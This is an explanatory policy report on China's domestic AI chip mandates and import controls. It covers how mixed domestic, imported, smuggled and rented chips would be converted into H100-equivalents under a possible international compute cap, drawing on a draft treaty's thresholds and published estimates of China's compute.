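# China's Domestic AI Chip Requirements and the Problem of Counting Mixed Chips Against a Compute Cap

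## What a cap on computing power would count

China's government requires or presses many state-funded computing centres to use Chinese AI chips. Private Chinese firms use those chips too, along with imported chips, smuggled chips and chips they rent remotely in foreign data centres. The chips in use therefore differ in speed, memory and reliability. These differences would become a diplomatic problem if an international agreement ever limited how much computing power China may hold or use, because somebody would have to convert every chip into a common unit before checking the total or sharing it out.

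### Operations and precision

A chip processes an AI model as a very large set of numbers arranged in grids called matrices. Training adjusts those numbers until the model's outputs improve, and inference runs the finished model for its users. Both consist mostly of multiplying matrices. An accelerator, or AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C, is a processor built for that arithmetic. It performs thousands of calculations in parallel, while an ordinary processor works on a handful at a time.

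Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one multiplication or one addition. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications and nearly as many additions, or about 2 × 10^9 operations. The rate of work is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s. An H100 has a specified peak of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that peak, it would finish the matrix multiplication in about two millionths of a second. The capacity of a whole data centre is usually given in EFLOPS, or 10^18 operations per second, which is roughly the peak rate of a thousand H100s.

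A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256 and four bits only 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less traffic to and from memory, so a chip can usually process more of them per second, but they also add rounding error, which is a problem for some calculations. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so two people can quote correct speeds for the same chip that differ by a factor of two. An agreement that didn't specify precision would leave room for disputes over which speed to count.

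### Capacity and use

A chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second, close to an H100, would perform 8.64 × 10^19 operations in a day (86,400 seconds) at full speed. Real workloads fall short of this, partly because the chip spends time waiting for data. A workload's utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that it achieves while running. At 40% utilisation, the day's total drops to about 3.5 × 10^19 operations.

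A capacity cap limits the installed operations per second that a country or user may hold. Under such a cap, this chip counts as 10^15 operations per second whether it runs all day or sits unused. A usage cap limits the operations actually carried out, in one training run or over a period. The chip would then count as 3.5 × 10^19 operations on a day like the one above, and as zero on a day when it is switched off.

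Capacity is easier to check than use. Inspectors can count hardware and look up its specification, but to measure use they need logs, power readings or a presence on site. However, a capacity cap is blunt because it treats a hospital's image classifier and the training of a frontier model alike. It also sets only an upper limit on use. A thousand of these chips can perform at most 8.64 × 10^22 operations in a day, but they may perform far fewer.

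Arms control treaties have used both forms. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by displacement, a single measure that covered ships of very different designs. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited an event instead, capping each underground nuclear test at 150 kilotons.

### The state of negotiations

No known agreement puts either kind of cap on China. The nearest thing to a negotiation in late 2026 is a dialogue on AI between the US and China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries created it at a September summit, along with a communication channel for serious incidents. China's State Council confirmed both in nearly the same words as the White House, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected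 the dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgment in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two presidents then met in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). None of these accounts mentions a limit on computing power. The presidents' next meeting is in mid-December.

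The United States restricts what China can buy. Bessent named Nvidia's H200 as the most advanced chip available to China under licence, and in mid-November the Commerce Department moved to tighten Chinese access further, including to chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. These US rules on sales and rentals may slow the growth of China's chip stock, but they don't limit its size, and China can still add as many of its own chips as it can make.

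### A draft agreement with numbers in it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows what an agreed limit might look like. It sets out the full text of a proposed treaty in fifteen articles, with the United States and China as its first leading members. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards human extinction as the likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods, so the limits they propose are severe. They say that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

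The draft's usage limits apply to single training runs:

| Operations in one run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| Above 10^22 | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10^23 | Ban on further training of models that predate the agreement |
| Above 10^24 | Ban on all training, apart from specific exemptions |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they used operations as a proxy. According to an estimate they cite, better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that trend held, a training run at the legal limit could match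 DeepSeek-V3 after one year. This is one reason the draft also restricts research.

Besides limiting usage, the draft requires any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a facility that the parties have declared and opened to monitoring. It measures other chips in "H100-equivalents", meaning their peak performance divided by that of one H100. The rule also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount on 16 H100s, however slow its chips are. The draft's examples of covered clusters include three eight-chip H100 servers in one building and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend chips.

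The threshold was set at 16 H100s partly because of how long a run would take on that many chips. An unmonitored cluster of 16, working on 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, could finish a small run of 10^22 operations in 7.3 days but would need about two years for a forbidden run of 10^24. The capacity threshold thus makes the usage limit enforceable. Cost and ease of detection also influenced the choice. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist spends, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. They accept that the threshold might later have to fall to eight.

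The draft treats numerical precision differently for usage and capacity. For usage, a training run counts as either its 16-bit equivalent or the plain number of operations in whatever format it used, whichever is higher, so training on 8-bit numbers doesn't lower the count. For capacity, the reference is the H100's 16-bit speed, or a measure from US export rules that multiplies speed by bit length. An H100 that doubles its speed by halving its precision still rates as one H100. A 16-chip cluster therefore has the same rating in either format, but at equal utilisation it would need about 14.6 days to reach 10^22 operations on 16-bit numbers, twice as long as on 8-bit numbers. Converting a capacity figure into a usage figure requires assuming a precision, and the result depends on that assumption.

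The draft is much less exact about what it applies to. It describes AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI computations, adds that repurposed hardware may count, and leaves a precise definition to an annex that has not been written. A new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, could propose changes to technical definitions as chips evolve, though the United States and China would each hold a veto. Scher and colleagues defend the vagueness by arguing that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. They focus instead on the combined speed of a cluster that someone could configure for AI work. They grant that other properties, such as fast memory, affect training, but judge that these matter less than operations per second. This measure works tolerably well for deciding whether a cluster is bigger than 16 H100s, since most data centres exceed that threshold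 many times over and a conversion error of 30% would rarely change the answer. It works less well for a cap on a country's total computing power, because every conversion error affects the total.

The draft does not cap a country's total computing power. It lets the two leading governments limit the annual production of AI chips, to stop any party from building up a stockpile and then withdrawing, but a country could hold any number of chips in monitored facilities. The main argument for a national cap is that limits on training don't restrict inference. Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable for the models of 2025, but wrote that controls would also have to cover inference once AI could automate much of AI development. A cap on installed capacity would constrain both training and inference, but it would also constrain every harmless use of the same chips, which is a major drawback.

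### The external count and the internal division

A national cap would require an external count and a separate internal division. The external count would check China's total computing power against the cap, and the other parties to the agreement would have to believe the result. The internal division would split the permitted total among Chinese users, such as cloud companies, universities and state laboratories.

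The draft agreement's register of clusters is a usable starting point for the external count. Each party would list the location, type and quantity of its chips within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and update the list at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Scher and colleagues distinguish two difficulties in compiling such a list. A government must find the clusters on its own territory, including those whose owners want to stay hidden, and foreign governments must be convinced that it has not concealed any clusters of its own.

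A complete list would still not be a total. Each model of chip needs a conversion factor, the number of H100-equivalents that one such chip counts as. The count then multiplies the number of chips of each model by that model's factor and adds up the results:

total = (number of chips of model A × factor for A) + (number of chips of model B × factor for B) + …

A small change in a chip's factor can greatly change how many more chips a country may add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cap is 1 million H100-equivalents and that China holds 1 million domestic chips of a single model. At a factor of 0.8, those chips count as 800,000 H100-equivalents and leave room for 200,000 H100s. At 0.6, they leave room for 400,000, twice as many. China would have reason to argue for the lower factor and the United States for the higher one, and under rules like those of the draft, either could veto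 a revision. The two governments might need an agreed unit even before there is a cap, because in the early stages that Scher and colleagues sketch, they exchange the locations and capacities of data centres in confidence every year.

Dividing the total among users within China raises a question of fairness. Other countries have little reason to care who holds which share, so long as the total is right, but the users care a great deal. Suppose that a state-funded centre and a private firm each receive an allowance of 10^18 operations per second, about a thousand H100-equivalents. The centre has to buy domestic chips, on which its workload reaches 30% utilisation, while the firm reaches 40% on imported ones. (These figures are invented too.) Despite their equal allowances, the firm completes 10^24 operations in 29 days while the centre needs 39, and the centre cannot close the gap by switching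 to the firm's chips.

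## What the domestic chip rules require, and what counts as domestic

The state-funded centre in that example has to buy domestic chips because of several measures rather than a single law. Cities have published targets, and officials have issued guidance known publicly only through press reports. State bodies keep lists of approved chips, public buyers follow their own purchasing rules, and Beijing controls which foreign chips enter the country. These measures differ in legal force. They also differ in whom they bind, which chips qualify and how they measure a quota, so a data centre can satisfy one and fail another.

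### Quotas for data centres

In March 2024, Shanghai's communications regulator and 11 other departments published a plan for newly built AI computing centres. By 2025, domestic products would make up more than half of their computing chips and more than half of their storage, according to SMM (2024), a market-news service. A year later, *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2025), a policy document on AI cloud computing, set a target of 200 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2027. More than 70% of it would be "self-controllable" (自主可控), a common official term for technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. Both targets are citywide goals rather than orders to a particular owner.

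In August 2025 the 50% quota reportedly became compulsory nationwide. PC Gamer's *China has reportedly told its data center operators to source more than 50%...* cites the South China Morning Post, whose source was one adviser in the data-centre industry. This is thin evidence for a national mandate, though reports of stricter guidance soon made it more plausible.

The stricter guidance is unpublished, and the main account of it is Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025). Two people familiar with the matter said in November 2025 that the government had told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide case by case on projects further along. The guidance covered Nvidia's H20,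 then the best chip the company could legally sell to China, and the more powerful H200 and B200, which US rules barred at the time but grey-market dealers sold widely.

The sources did not identify the agencies behind the order, and it was unclear whether it applied nationwide or only in certain provinces. It is also unclear how regulators would measure completion. A project may spend half its budget on land and buildings before it installs any servers, so it could be 30% complete by spending and still have no chips installed.

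The most ambitious measure was still a draft in June 2026. According to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Bloomberg, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on AI data centres over five years. The centres would form one connected network by 2028, and the state telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of it. Local suppliers would provide at least 80% of the "core technology", a category that includes AI chips. As written, this is looser than the November guidance, which allowed no foreign AI chips in new projects.

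### Approved lists, price preferences and subsidies

In December 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology added AI processors from Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon to a list of approved suppliers, Agarwal reported in *China turns to domestic AI chips, looks to cut dependence*, citing the Financial Times. The list is part of Xinchuang, a long-running campaign to replace Western hardware and software in sensitive Chinese systems. It was to go to ministries, state-owned companies and public institutions to encourage them to favour local processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers*.

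A separate list appeared on 26 May 2026. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* (Li, 2026) reported that two state bodies that evaluate information security and secrecy had certified nine AI chips from seven makers as "secure and reliable" for three years. The nine are Huawei's Ascend 310 and Ascend 910, two chips from Alibaba, and one each from Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads. All nine received only Level I certification, and DIGITIMES noted that the evaluators had announced no higher certification for AI chips. The certified chips form a de facto procurement catalogue for government agencies and central state-owned enterprises, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*.

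Cambricon is on the December list but not the May one. Makers choose whether to submit a chip for testing, so Cambricon's absence doesn't show that its chips failed. But a ministry that bought them would be following one official list and not the other.

Chinese procurement law favors domestic products by adjusting bid prices. Evaluators subtract 20% from the price of a domestic product before comparing bids, according to SESEC's *China to Grant 20% Price Edge for Domestic Goods in Government Procurement*, a summary from a European standards project. A domestic server priced at 120 million yuan is therefore treated as if it cost 96 million, and beats a foreign one at 100 million. The domestic bid wins on price as long as it is less than 1.25 times the foreign bid (1 ÷ 0.8). The legal definition of a domestic product comes from the General Office of the State Council's *国务院办公厅关于在政府采购中实施本国产品标准及相关政策的通知*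 (2025), a notice on government procurement that took effect in January 2026.

Subsidies also encourage companies to buy domestic chips, and private firms can receive them. Jiang's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips* reports that a 2024 draft from Beijing's city government offered to help local companies buy Chinese-made graphics processors, in proportion to their investment in computing services. The draft gave no amount, but it set a goal of self-sufficiency in AI computing infrastructure by 2027. Other subsidies lower electricity bills, because domestic chips tend to use more energy for the same work, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* puts these energy subsidies at up to 50% for companies that buy chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. A 50% discount would cancel the extra electricity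 cost of a chip that uses twice as much energy per operation, but it wouldn't help a data centre whose grid connection is already at its limit.

### Beijing's handling of H200 imports

China's import controls can restrict even a private company that takes no public money. Washington has allowed H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Beijing has let in far fewer H200s. About 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong in early November 2026, awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the matter. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

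The restriction also depends on what the chips are for. In July 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could get permission to buy limited quantities of H200s for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. If this is accurate, Beijing is limiting imported chips to the work where they are hardest to replace with domestic ones. Like the November guidance, this policy is known from unnamed sources.

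Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent.

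### Which users count as state-funded

The November guidance, as Reuters described it, applies to projects that have received any state funds. Read literally, it could cover most of the industry, because most Chinese data centres have had some public help with construction. AI data-centre projects in China have received more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, by Reuters' count of government tenders.

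Suppose a private firm builds a centre for 1 billion yuan, and a district government contributes 20 million of that, or 2%. Under the literal reading, the firm has to fill the whole centre with domestic chips. If "state-funded" meant majority state ownership, the firm could install any chip it managed to import. Officials appear to have applied the literal reading at least once. A private technology company with state funding had planned to install Nvidia chips at a site in a north-western province, and the directive led to the project's suspension before construction began. It is less clear whether indirect help, such as cheap land or discounted electricity, also counts as funding.

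Other measures differ in scope. Shanghai's 2024 target covers newly built centres, regardless of who pays for them. The approved lists apply to purchases by ministries and state-owned companies, and the draft national network would rely mostly on two state operators.

None of these approaches deals well with renting. In late 2025 the cybersecurity school of Beihang University, a public university in Beijing, invited bids from suppliers to rent it H200-level computing power, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The university would not be building a data centre, so a rule about data-centre projects would not obviously apply. Any later division of a cap would therefore have to settle whether a state user's obligation covers the computing it funds, owns or uses. The obligation might cover most new centres in China if any state funding counts, but it would exclude many private centres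 if it depends on state ownership.

### What makes a chip domestic

A modern accelerator contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, packaged beside stacks of fast memory. One company may design the chip, a second make the logic dies and a third make the memory, so "domestic" could refer to any of the three.

Whether Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as domestic depends on whether the definition is based on where a chip is designed or where its parts are made. Huawei designed the 910C, which was its leading AI chip in 2025. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, cites a teardown, in which analysts open a chip to identify its parts, that found foreign logic dies and memory. The logic dies came from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's H200, and the memory came from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI reports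 that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large quantities of foreign logic wafers and memory in 2024 and 2025.

Huawei is now moving its production towards SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, but it still depends partly on foreign memory. Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei's 2026 output is 1.5 million Ascend chips. Of those, it expects 430,000 to be 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled memory and 80,000 to be newer Ascend 950DTs with smuggled memory. These 510,000 chips, about a third of the year's output, would fail a test requiring Chinese memory. A strict definition would shrink the supply of qualifying chips just as more buyers had to use them, so regulators who want the quotas met have a practical reason to leave the term loosely defined.

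Under the State Council's procurement notice, a domestic product must be made in China, and Chinese-made components must account for a set share of its component costs. For some products, key components and key production steps must also be Chinese. "Made in China" means that manufacturing, processing or assembly in Chinese customs territory has turned the parts into a new product with a new name and use. Repackaging or relabeling doesn't count. Production in a bonded zone, an area inside China with special customs treatment, does count, according to the official guidance on the notice, the Ministry of Finance and Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *关于贯彻落实《国务院办公厅关于在政府采购中实施本国产品标准及相关政策的通知》的意见* (2025).

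The cost shares will vary by product, and the finance ministry sets them with the ministries responsible for each industry. Until the component requirement for a product takes effect, the product only has to be made in China to count as domestic. This test is very weak for AI hardware, because public buyers usually purchase complete servers rather than separate chips. Under the notice's wording, a server assembled in China around foreign accelerators could count as domestic unless the tender separately restricted the chips.

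A bid from August 2026 shows how the interim test works in practice. The cloud company 首信云技术有限公司 certified in its *关于符合本国产品标准的声明函* (2026), filed on Beijing's public tendering platform, that two models of GPU server and a Huawei network switch were domestic products. It gave the maker and factory address of each. It left the standard placeholder text in the fields for the share of Chinese components, the key components and the key production steps, as the form's notes allow until the requirements take effect. It also declared that domestic products made up 100% of the bid's cost. The declaration doesn't name the accelerator in either server model, so it shows where the servers were made but very little about the chips inside.

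Approval by model name has a related weakness, because two chips with the same name could differ in origin. The May 2026 list includes the "Ascend 910", which is also the name of the series that includes the 910B and 910C. According to Epoch AI, many of the 910C's logic dies reportedly came from TSMC, so others may have come from elsewhere. An inspector would have to open the chips or trace their parts to tell the difference. Under a national cap, this would matter only inside China, because foreign inspectors would give both chips the same conversion factor if their peak performance were the same.

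### What the percentage measures

The rules that set percentages apply them to different quantities.

| Measure | Status | Threshold | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai plan, 2024 | Published | Over 50% by 2025 | Computing chips in newly built centres |
| Shanghai policy, 2025 | Published | Over 70% by 2027 | The city's AI computing capacity |
| National quota, August 2025 | Reported | Over 50% | Chips in data centres |
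| Guidance, November 2025 | Reported, unpublished | 100% | AI chips in new state-funded projects |
| National network, June 2026 | Reported draft | At least 80% | "Core technology", unit not reported |

Counting chips gives a very different domestic share from counting operations when one chip is much faster than the other. On peak speed, Huawei's Ascend 910B, the predecessor of the 910C, counts as about 0.34 H100-equivalents and an H200 as about 1.0. In a centre with 500 of each, half the chips are domestic, but they supply only 170 of the 670 H100-equivalents, or about 25% of operations.

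Raising the quota to 80% narrows the gap without closing it. With 800 910Bs and 200 H200s, the domestic chips supply 272 H100-equivalents out of 472, or about 58%. In general, if d is the domestic share by count:

domestic share of operations = 0.34d ÷ (0.34d + 1 − d)

The same formula gives the share of domestic chips needed to meet an operations target. With these two models, domestic chips provide 50% of a centre's operations when they make up about 75% of its chips, 70% when they make up 87%, and 80% when they make up 92%. Shanghai's move from requiring half of the chips to be domestic to requiring 70% of computing capacity would therefore raise the required share of chips from 50% to about 87%. The gap between the share of chips and the share of operations would shrink if the domestic chips were faster, and disappear if both models had the same peak speed.

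A quota by count also rewards buying the cheapest domestic chips that qualify. A firm that wants 1,000 H200s can meet its quota with 1,000 of these domestic chips and use them lightly or not at all. PC Gamer described firms trying to get the most out of the number of faster Nvidia chips that the quota allows. A quota by operations gives more credit to a firm that buys strong domestic chips, but somebody has to set a conversion factor for every chip model.

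Even Shanghai's operations target is ambiguous, because the sentence that sets it does not specify a numerical precision. A 70% share of 200 EFLOPS leaves at most 60 EFLOPS for other chips, which is about 61,000 H100s at 16-bit precision but only about 30,000 at 8-bit. The same policy encourages cloud companies to build computing capacity abroad and link it to clusters in China. If that overseas capacity were excluded from the calculation, a company could meet the target at home while running foreign chips elsewhere.

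A third possible measure is share of cost, which Shanghai already uses in procurement. Shanghai Municipal Finance Bureau and Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于贯彻落实政府采购本国产品标准及政策有关事项的通知* (2026) gives a bid with several products the 20% deduction on its entire price if domestic products make up at least 80% of its cost. In a tender open to imports, a supplier could offer 80 million yuan of Chinese servers, switches and services with 20 million yuan of foreign accelerators and still get the deduction on the full 100 million yuan.

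A domestic share measured by spending changes with prices even when the hardware stays the same. By late October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. If a server with eight 910Bs cost 1.5 million yuan throughout (an invented price), a centre buying equal numbers of the two would have spent about 43% of its server budget on domestic machines at the earlier H200 price and about 20% at the later one.

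For the draft national network, how the 80% domestic share is measured may matter more than the figure itself. If the planners mean 80% of spending on core technology, and accelerators make up half of that spending, a centre could buy Chinese equipment for everything else and still spend 40% of its accelerator budget on foreign chips. If they mean 80% of computing operations, foreign chips would have to be rare.

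### Evidence on compliance

Many Chinese buyers, including public ones, have continued to seek Nvidia chips. Reuters examined more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures, and found projects worth more than 23 billion yuan (over $3 billion) designed around restricted Nvidia processors (AsiaOne, *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects*, November 2026). The buyers included ventures backed by local governments, universities and regional computing centres, and some were already operating the chips.

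The total includes planned investments alongside completed ones, and the cost of buildings and power systems as well as chips, so it doesn't measure violations of Chinese rules. One site in Gansu province was expected to receive thousands of Nvidia chips by the end of the year, but it is unclear whether they arrived. Some projects may also have passed the 30% mark before the guidance came out, or have had no state funding. Still, if the rule were broad and strictly enforced, few government-backed ventures should be planning openly around Nvidia hardware.

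In July 2025, a company owned by the government of Binhai county, in Jiangsu province, issued a tender for 48 servers for a project that LexisNexis's report lists among those with interest in the H200. A month later, the air force's medical university in Xi'an sought eight H200s to train a language model for medical use. Both tenders came before the November guidance, so they show what public buyers wanted but not whether any defied the guidance.

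Some later purchases are also on record, but they are small. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by the Washington research organisation C4ADS, examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, before and after the guidance was issued. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. One buyer was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an institute under the industry ministry that added Huawei and Cambricon to its approved suppliers. It obtained four A100s, an older Nvidia model, for a communications management platform. C4ADS (2026) warns that its count is almost certainly too low, because it includes only chips named in the documents. The November guidance may not have covered the academy's purchase, since buying four chips for an institute is different from building a data centre.

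The evidence of enforcement is better at the border and at the start of construction. Beijing has kept most of the H200s out, and its directive halted the project in the north-west. Officials can stop a shipment or refuse a new site more easily than find a few Nvidia servers inside a large mixed order. The rules probably affect large, new and visible projects most.

### The case for the rules and the case against them

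Recent events have strengthened the security-of-supply argument more than any other. A centre designed around Nvidia chips depends on decisions by the US government and by Nvidia, which stopped shipping even chips that it had a licence to sell. Operators of the projects in the Reuters review now face delays or expensive redesigns around domestic hardware. The economist Tan Kong Yam says in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) that China "cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders". A centre that had already adapted its software to Ascend chips would be less affected if Nvidia shipments stopped.

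The rules also create customers for Chinese chipmakers, which have struggled to sell even competitive products because developers are used to Nvidia's reliable software. A company with few users has trouble finding the faults in its software, and those faults put off new users. A guaranteed public market may break this cycle. The revenue could pay for better chips, and suppliers of wafers and memory would gain along with the chip designers.

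But the rules reduce the computing power available to the users they bind. A data hall with room for 1,000 accelerators would have about 1,000 H100-equivalents if filled with H200s, but only 340 if filled with 910Bs. Reuters noted when the November guidance was issued that the policy risked widening the gap with the United States. The import restrictions have a similar effect nationally. By holding back the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, Beijing has forgone about 600,000 H100-equivalents, roughly two-thirds of the 880,000 that Epoch AI estimates Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce in all of 2026.

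Much of the disagreement depends on whether demand or manufacturing limits China's chip output. A quota could raise sales when buyers were avoiding domestic chips, but in late 2026 buyers are queuing for them. SMIC was running at 98% of capacity, an analyst told Kok and colleagues, and customers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Epoch AI identifies fast memory as the tightest constraint on Huawei. Under these conditions another quota mostly changes who gets the chips, and private firms outside the rules wait longer. The remaining argument is over whether assured demand might justify new factories in the long run. But SMIC invested $8.1 billion in 2025 and planned to hold spending at that level in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and US restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit what more spending could buy.

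Under a capacity cap, a centre bound by the domestic chip rules could in principle match its rival's peak performance by installing more chips. An allowance of 1,000 H100-equivalents would permit 1,000 H200s or about 2,940 910Bs. But the bound centre would have to find those chips during a shortage and pay for almost three times as many processors and the space to house them.

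## Which chips China has, and how well the number is known

A rule for dividing a cap needs a national total, and no published total for China is precise. Chinese users get computing power from legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and rented chips in data centres abroad, and the evidence is much better for some sources than for others. The estimates also cover different chips, and two can differ by a million H100-equivalents solely because only one includes rented chips.

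### A count by origin

The most detailed public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the analyst Aqib Zakaria wrote for the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026. Zakaria estimated the number of chips from each origin and converted them to H100-equivalents using 8-bit speeds. The total was about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Origin | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
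|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 1.97 million | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | About 380,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Domestic | 2.45 million | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | No chip count | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The evidence is best for legal imports, because the sellers are public companies whose filings show roughly what they sold to China. The main uncertainty is the number of A100s, because Nvidia sold the same version worldwide until US controls stopped its sale to China in October 2022. Later sales are easier to attribute to China because Nvidia then designed chips specifically for Chinese buyers. It sold the A800 and H800 until October 2023 and the much slower H20 until April 2025.

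For domestic chips, ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data on Huawei and mostly company reports for the other makers. Some of these numbers were already old, such as the one for Iluvatar CoreX, which stops at June 2025. The count also leaves out at least two small makers that have each shipped 10,000 chips or more, because they publish no specifications.

| Model or maker | Chips | H100-equivalents | Per chip |
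|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 | 0.32 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,500 | 0.66 |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 600 | 0.19 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
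| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | 0.24 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 | 0.15 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 | 0.19 |

Huawei made about half of these domestic chips, but its chips supply 77% of domestic capacity. Alibaba's 470,000 chips together have less capacity than 100,000 Ascend 910Cs. Among legally imported chips, the H20 accounts for 76% of the chips but 48% of the capacity.

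Rented chips are the largest group and the least certain. ChinaTalk assigned a range of sizes to each known project, such as a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. It did the same for data centres in the United States, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, using tender documents and press reports, and then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. It calculated the total many times, using random values from all these ranges. ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, but none would say.

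The US government may not know either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an American agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that even a modest share of US cloud capacity could add more than 60% to China's computing power. ChinaTalk similarly estimates that rented chips add 56% to the 1.82 million H100-equivalents inside China.

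The distance between China and these data centres seems unlikely to matter much for large training runs, because the heavy traffic passes between chips inside the data centre. Engineers in China only need to send instructions and collect results. ChinaTalk suggests that the distance makes the rented chips unsuitable for such runs, but one reader objected that the delay from distance shouldn't matter much, and thought that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

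The overall range of 1.8 to 4.8 million looks like a simple sum of the four separate ranges, whose low ends add up to 1.75 million and high ends to 4.82 million. To reach either extreme, all four estimates would have to be badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors were unrelated, the standard approximation of taking the square root of the sum of their squares would give a narrower range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million. But some errors are probably related, since an analyst who misjudges how well Chinese firms evade US controls could get both smuggling and rentals wrong.

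A second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, worked from demand, estimating how much computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also reached about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared their estimates only after finishing them. Their agreement is some evidence that the total is not wrong by a factor of ten, but Corvino admits to a lot of guesswork, so the near-exact match is probably luck.

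A chip count can make China's computing capacity look much larger than it is. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put China's stock in 2025 at 4.6 million accelerators, against 14.3 million in the United States. ChinaTalk's figures imply a similar 4.8 million chips inside China, but these average 0.38 H100-equivalents each, for a total of 1.82 million H100-equivalents.

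### How many chips were smuggled

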